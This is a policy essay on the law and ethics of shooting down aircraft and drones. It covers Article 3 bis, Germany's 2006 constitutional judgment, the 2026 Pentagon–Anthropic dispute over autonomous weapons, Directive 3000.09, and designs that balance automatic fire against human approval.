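Read literally, Article 3 *bis* protects civil drones. ICAO treats a drone as an aircraft, and the Convention has had an article on "pilotless aircraft" since 1944. ICAO also classifies balloons as aircraft. When an American fighter destroyed a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, China called it a civilian airship and protested against the use of force, while the United States said it was spying. Within eight days, American fighters shot down three more objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. President Biden said they were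 most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

Several things weaken the literal reading. The Convention doesn't apply to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service, so the article would protect neither an attack drone nor the border agency's drone in Texas. Many lawyers think the article covers only foreign aircraft, because the Convention deals with international aviation, and most small drones never leave the country where they took off. The drafters were also thinking about passengers. States that have passed laws letting soldiers or police shoot down drones don't seem to regard the article as an obstacle.

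International law probably gives a foreign civil drone some protection, but lets a state justify destroying it much more easily than an aircraft with people aboard. An international delivery drone that strays near a prison may one day test this. Until then, a drone's owner gets more practical protection from national law on property and police powers.

### The German judgment of 2006

Article 3 *bis* does not settle what a state may do to its own airliner when hijackers use it as a weapon. Germany legislated on this after the 11 September 2001 attacks and after a man in a stolen motor glider threatened to crash into a Frankfurt bank tower in January 2003. Its Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody evidently meant to use it against human lives and there was no other way to stop it. Several frequent flyers, including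 the former interior minister Gerhart Baum, challenged the provision, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void on 15 February 2006.

The Court's main argument starts from Article 1 of the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. No other interest can outweigh it, including the lives of other people. The passengers and crew of a hijacked airliner are already helpless victims of the hijackers. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it treats them as mere objects of an operation to rescue others and gives them no say over their own lives. The Court would therefore not let the state weigh innocent lives by number, as in the example of flight 752, even if the figures were certain.

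The judges considered several replies and rejected them all:

- **The passengers will die in any case.** Human life has the same protection however little of it remains.
- **They accepted the risk when they boarded.** The Court considered this an unrealistic fiction.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** This describes them as things, which is just what the constitution forbids.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

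The Court also doubted that anyone would have the facts needed to decide. A minister would have only minutes, and would rely on reports from pilots who could see little of what was happening in the cabin. Hijackers might change their minds, or passengers might overpower them. The order to fire would often rest on suspicion, and by the time anyone was certain it might be too late. This reasoning would hold even if the argument from dignity failed, and flights 655 and 752 support it, since the crews that shot them down were sure of things that were untrue.

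The Court objected only to shooting down aircraft with innocent people aboard. It held that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers doesn't violate their dignity, because they chose to attack and could save themselves by stopping. The same applies if nobody is aboard. The judges expressly mentioned uncrewed aircraft, years before drones became a common threat.

Even so, the judges struck down the whole provision because, as they read it, the constitution at that time did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in a domestic emergency. The full Court relaxed this in 2012 for exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In the 2006 judgment, the Court did not decide what the state may do in a war, or whether a pilot who shot down a hijacked airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime.

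### Objections to the judgment

Many critics argue that if a hijacked airliner carrying 150 people is about to hit a full stadium, a government that obeys the Court may lose the 150 and thousands more in the stadium, who also have dignity and a right to life. The Court's defenders answer that failing to save people is different from killing them, and that the state can choose how to protect people but has no such choice about its duty not to kill the innocent. The central disagreement is whether that difference can justify letting thousands die, and the judgment asserts an answer more than it argues for one.

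A more technical objection concerns the word "object". Using someone as a means normally requires that the person's presence serve the plan. The passengers' presence does not help a fighter pilot stop the aircraft, and the pilot would fire much more readily if the cabin were empty. On this view their deaths are a foreseen side effect, like civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, which the law of war sometimes permits. This is a fair point about using people as means, but the Court's idea of dignity is wider. The Court also objects to a state deciding by itself which of its innocent citizens may live.

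Others doubt that any government would comply. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order the aircraft shot down in such an emergency despite the judgment, relying on an unwritten defence of extreme necessity. The pilot would then have to choose between disobeying an order and risking a trial for homicide. Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* stages such a trial and asks the audience for a verdict. When German television broadcast it in 2016, more than 80% of those who voted acquitted the pilot, which suggests that the Court's position is unpopular.

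Under the judgment, the air force may still intercept a hijacked aircraft, try to force it off course or make it land, threaten to use weapons, and fire warning shots.

### Germany's drone law

Germany's recent drone law amends the same Aviation Security Act. The bill, which the federal cabinet approved in November 2025, lets the armed forces use weapons against uncrewed aircraft as a last resort when helping a state's police prevent an especially serious accident. The defence ministry makes the decision, an arrangement meant to shorten the chain of approvals. The government has also given the federal police, who guard airports and railways, their own powers against drones.

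Because the law covers only aircraft with nobody aboard, the Court's reasoning allows it. The law is more open to challenge under the constitutional limit on using soldiers at home. A drone carrying explosives towards a crowd could well cause the kind of catastrophe the Court had in mind in 2012, but one photographing a power station probably couldn't, so the police would have to deal with it. (Soldiers have separate powers to guard their own bases.) If the danger spreads across more than one of Germany's states, the constitution requires the federal government as a whole to decide, as the Court confirmed in 2013, but a drone can cross a state border before the cabinet can meet.

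The law also depends on somebody knowing that the aircraft is uncrewed. The 2006 judgment covers a minister who knows there are passengers aboard, but not a soldier who sincerely believes there are none, like those who fired at a suspected drone over Borris with an airliner overhead. Such a soldier isn't treating anyone as an object, but may still be guilty of negligence. The Court has never said how small the chance of people aboard must be before the state may fire. That chance is practically zero for a quadcopter that a camera shows clearly at 200 metres. When a silent track appears at night at the speed of a light aircraft, whether anyone is aboard may be the most important thing the defending crew don't know.

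## The dispute over letting machines decide to fire

In 2026, drone defence became a test case in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

### The laser over a sleeping base

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave his account of the clash with Anthropic on a podcast on 6 March. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he asked "who could oppose" a laser that autonomously shoots down drones over a base where the soldiers are asleep. In the version he gave Pirate Wires (2026), hundreds of drones descend on the base at night, too many for people to stop.

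Michael says that during three months of negotiations Anthropic agreed to an exception for this case, and to another for hypersonic missiles that leave only 90 seconds to respond. He didn't want to rely on exceptions at all, because he couldn't predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years.

Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic describes the question as routine. Michael took it as a sign that the software might refuse to work in the next operation and leave troops at risk. This is a reasonable worry about any supplier of a drone defence, since a gun that loses its targeting software during an attack is useless.

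Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. In a company statement, chief executive Dario Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

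### What each side contests

The sharpest disagreement is over what Amodei said about missile defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael asked Amodei in early December 2025 whether Anthropic would help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official described a similar answer to a question about a nuclear missile, at a meeting in January. Anthropic called the accusation "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm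 his account.

The two sides were much closer on drones. By Michael's own account, Anthropic was willing to allow the laser to defend a base while its troops slept. They could not agree on who would decide the next unforeseen case.

The Pentagon's statements on autonomous weapons are hard to reconcile. On 26 February its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying them. Eight days later, Michael said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy. The statements could both be true under different definitions, and Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The Pentagon's definition includes a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which the Navy has had since 1980.

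The sleeping-soldiers example is also a weak argument for needing Claude, because weapons such as Phalanx already shoot at incoming objects without a language model, and such a model may take too long to answer. The simulation by Ullah and colleagues gives some support to both sides on reliability, because the cheaper model wasted defenders on harmless objects and the stronger one didn't.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut off its defence work. A federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic had asked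 the full court to rehear the case.

Michael says Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, partly over "lethal autonomy without human authorization".

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon already had a policy on weapons like Michael's laser. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

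The group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a model of aircraft. An operator who marks eight approaching drones on a screen and tells the turrets to shoot them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator tells the turrets to shoot any Shahed that appears, the same turrets become autonomous weapons.

The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The American government calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" in a paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise that judgment hours earlier by choosing where and when the weapon may fire and at what kind of target.

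It does require any engagement afterwards to stay within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or ask the operator. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 is right, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" lacked that information.

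Most autonomous weapons need a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Their checks include the testing, the legal review and how the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Michael holds one of the three posts that approve development.

However, his laser might not need their approval. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous. These weapons must target equipment, not people. Since 2023, a similar exemption has covered supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

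The laser needs the full review if it operates while everyone on the base is asleep, but if one soldier is awake at the console and can switch off the beam, it counts as supervised and qualifies for the exemption.

The exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, so a laser intended for drones qualifies even if it could also hit a helicopter. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and a legal review, but they skip the review in which three senior officials would consider that risk. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for weapons that aren't exempt.

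Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the Defense Department had ever triggered the full review process before the 2023 revision. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons the review covered.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade AI that troops depend on, which addresses Michael's worry about suppliers. The deadline for the update has passed, and the latest version cited here is from 2023, so some of the details above may have changed.

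Senator Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such a mistake so that the country hosting American forces would expel them. This is a serious danger for any weapon that follows a fixed identification rule, because an enemy who works out the rule can practise against it.

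Congress has considered writing the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would make the senior review a legal requirement and define some of what human judgment involves. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and when Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

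The register could be especially useful for drone defence. In 2003, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned from it about the false missile tracks that another unit had already seen.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon in its own right. A program that labels tracks doesn't fire, but an operator with only two seconds and the label to go on will probably act on it. The current definitions could class a gun used this way as semi-autonomous because a person formally selects each target.

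In November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected version of new guidance on counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says it is meant to reform slow approvals for buying and fielding them. Faster buying makes the quality of the remaining checks more important, though it doesn't have to mean less testing.

### The case for automatic fire

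The most familiar argument for letting machines decide to fire is speed. A jet-powered drone can leave an operator only a few seconds, and a swarm can leave even less for each target. Better radar and more operators help, as the turret example showed. The directive's definition of a target group suggests another solution, in which one person approves a whole formation at once and the software divides up the shots. This keeps a human in the loop and takes almost no extra time. It works badly if a friendly interceptor is flying among the attackers, because the operator may approve it as a target along with the rest.

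A related argument is that nobody is aboard a drone. John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in 2006 that machines should target machines and leave people to target people. Many objections to autonomous weapons concern a machine choosing to kill a person, and these don't apply to a gun that destroys an empty aircraft. But the weapon first has to identify the aircraft as empty. The Tornado crew died because software classified their jet as a missile, another target with nobody aboard.

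Defenders of automatic fire also point out that a base is a small, well-marked place. A commander can close the air above it and warn everyone who might fly there, but can't do the same for a weapon that roams a battlefield. This is probably their best argument, if the warnings work. In Texas, the military shot down a border agency's drone inside military airspace, so marking the boundary didn't ensure that the people firing knew about a friendly flight. Bullets and laser beams can also leave the closed area.

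The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could be more careful than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves and can wait before firing. This is less persuasive for air defence, where the turret may be expendable but the soldiers it protects aren't, so there is still pressure to fire early.

All these arguments depend on how many lives automatic fire would save. Suppose that *H* hostile drones attack each month, that waiting for approval lets through an extra share *d* of them, and that each of those kills *L* people on average. Without approval, the weapon would also fire at *F* harmless objects a month. An operator would stop a share *c* of these shots, and each mistaken shot kills *M* people on average. Requiring approval saves lives overall if

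*F* × *c* × *M* > *H* × *d* × *L*

The table uses invented numbers for a base in a war zone and for a city. In both places, waiting for the operator lets through an extra 5% of hostile drones, each of which kills 0.3 people on average. The operator also stops half of the mistaken shots.

| | Base in a war zone | City |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones a month | 200 | 0.1 |
| Lives lost a month because approval takes time | 3 | 0.0015 |
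| Harmless objects the weapon would fire at each month | 10 | 50 |
| Average deaths per mistaken shot | 0.002 (one object in 1,000 is a two-seat aircraft) | 0.01 (one object in 10,000 is an airliner carrying 100 people) |
| Lives saved a month by the operator | 0.01 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, automatic fire is much better for the base, and requiring an operator's approval is much better for the city. Friendly jets could reverse the result at the base. If all 10 harmless objects were two-seat jets whose crews would die, requiring approval there would save 10 lives a month and lose 3.

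### The case against it

The formula also shows that supervision that exists only on paper does harm. If an operator approves everything, *c* is zero, and requiring approval leads to deaths in both places without preventing any. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little time, rote training and a habit of trusting the machine, so *c* was probably low. An army can measure *c* with a method from airport security, where scanners insert pictures of imaginary weapons into the images of real bags to test whether the screener notices. A counter-drone system could insert false tracks in quiet hours, with the weapon locked, to show a commander whether the operators were stopping anything.

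The gravest danger is that the system will misidentify a crewed aircraft and fire on it. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people misidentify aircraft too, as the captain of the Gettysburg did with two Navy jets. But a tired officer's mistake happens once, on one ship, and the next officer may catch it, while a fault in software shared by 30 turrets can make all of them misread the same kind of aircraft on the same night. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, has argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before somebody corrects it. Limiting the number of shots the weapon can fire before it needs human approval again would reduce that damage, although a large swarm might require more shots than the limit allows.

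Falling debris is a weaker objection to automation itself, because wreckage falls the same way whether a person or a machine fired. A person could wait until the drone is over a field, but a designer can also program the gun not to fire in certain sectors. Software may even be better at this, since it is hard to judge by eye where wreckage will land. Deciding whether to let a drone through because it is over houses is harder, and a commander should do that before the raid.

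In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who is responsible when a weapon chooses its own target and kills the wrong people. It seems unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't foresee the choice, or the commander, who didn't make it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Blame is easier to assign when a gun follows fixed rules. A commander who sets a turret to fire at anything unidentified can foresee that it may hit a friendly drone whose radio has failed, and deserves much of the blame if it does. Assigning blame is harder when software has learned from examples to recognise drones, because it may be impossible to explain why it mistook a particular paraglider for one.

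Good records would help in both cases, as the unanswered questions about the F/A-18 and flight 752 show. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of targeting data would be a modest reform with a large benefit, but only if someone outside the unit could read them.

Automatic fire could also spread from the battlefield to the city. Michael's example involves "a military base", and the directive's exemption for bases applies equally to one in Syria and one on the edge of San Diego. Lasers have already moved from the army to the Mexican border, and there are plans to use them at Cape Canaveral. The law can stop the spread, as the American rule for police and prison agencies does by requiring a qualified officer to carry out each action personally. Military bases at home have no equally clear public rule, and they need one because almost every silent drone over an American city is harmless.

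### The Red Cross, the UN talks and the ethicists

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area with no civilians, and a person able to step in would have to supervise them.

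A supervised turret that shoots at Shaheds over an empty stretch of front could meet all of the Red Cross's conditions. The same turret in Kyiv would fail the condition about civilians, which is hard to accept for a city under attack every night. An ordinary commercial quadcopter isn't military by nature. It becomes a lawful target when an enemy uses it for military purposes, but a missing Remote ID broadcast doesn't show such use. The conditions would therefore rule out automatic fire at commercial drones based on an identification rule, even on a battlefield.

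Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Britain uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". The United States prefers the wording about judgment in its own directive.

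The sleeping base shows why the choice between "judgment" and "control" matters. A commander who studies the threat, closes the airspace and switches on the laser at ten in the evening has exercised judgment, but nobody has control at three in the morning, when everyone is asleep. A treaty based on judgment could allow this, while one based on control would presumably require somebody to stay awake. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in drafts from 2025 was an attempt to combine the two.

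The negotiating group had a mandate to finish its work in 2026. It scheduled two sessions for that year, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, before the convention's review conference in November. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that nearly all the others want.

Ethicists who oppose autonomous weapons often have fewer objections to purely defensive ones. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argues that a person must deliberate before any decision to take a human life, because a machine can't appreciate what it is taking. Shooting down an empty drone involves no such decision. But if the operator can't be sure the aircraft is empty, Asaro's requirement seems to apply, and more strongly as the chance of people aboard rises.

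"Purely defensive" is also less clear than it sounds. A laser that protects a barracks can equally protect a column advancing into another country, and the directive's exemption covers vehicles as well as bases. Drone defence is easier to justify mostly because the target is a machine and the area is small. A defensive purpose adds urgency but doesn't make the target easier to identify.

### Designs between automatic fire and human approval

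Designers can let a system take some actions automatically and require human approval for others. One design lets the system jam a suspect drone automatically but requires a person to approve gunfire. The directive already treats the two differently, since it exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from the senior review. Jamming a hobbyist's drone by mistake usually causes some annoyance, and the time jamming takes gives the operator a chance to look at the camera.

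The danger after jamming is that an operator may treat an object's continued flight as evidence that it is hostile. Some attack drones keep flying because they have no radio link to jam, but so do gulls, balloons and light aircraft. Jamming stops most ordinary drones, so a higher proportion of the remaining objects are ones that nobody should shoot, and the operator needs better evidence than before. The system shouldn't jam satellite navigation automatically near an airport.

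Another design allows automatic fire only in closed airspace. The system would accept the setting only while a closure is in force, and would return to human approval as soon as a friendly aircraft entered the zone or missed its time to leave. The permission should also expire. If automatic mode ended every 30 minutes unless an officer renewed it, nobody could forget about it for a whole night, as the officer in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown may have done. Renewal would give a busy crew one more task, which they might miss during a raid. An alarm a few minutes before the deadline would reduce that risk.

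This design relies on civilian pilots knowing that the airspace is closed. Airlines know that Ukraine has closed its whole airspace to civil flights for years, but a base that closes a few kilometres of airspace at an hour's notice can't assume that every balloonist has heard.

A third possibility is an automatic hold, which stops the system from firing on its own when its identification equipment isn't working properly. The system would regularly check its IFF against an aircraft it knows to be friendly, and compare its radar picture with the positions that airliners broadcast. At Tehran, this comparison would have revealed the misaligned display if the launcher had received the broadcasts and its radar had been on when the earlier flights left. On the Gettysburg, a failed IFF check could have triggered a warning on the captain's screen before he fired.

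An enemy could jam the IFF signal or broadcast false positions to trigger a hold just before an attack, so the hold should pass the decision to a person rather than disable the weapon altogether. It should also show that person which evidence has become unreliable and leave the other sensors running. The crew would take longer to fire, and some drones might get through. In a war zone, the commander may decide to override the hold and accept the risk to friendly aircraft, but should first warn the crews of those aircraft to stay away.
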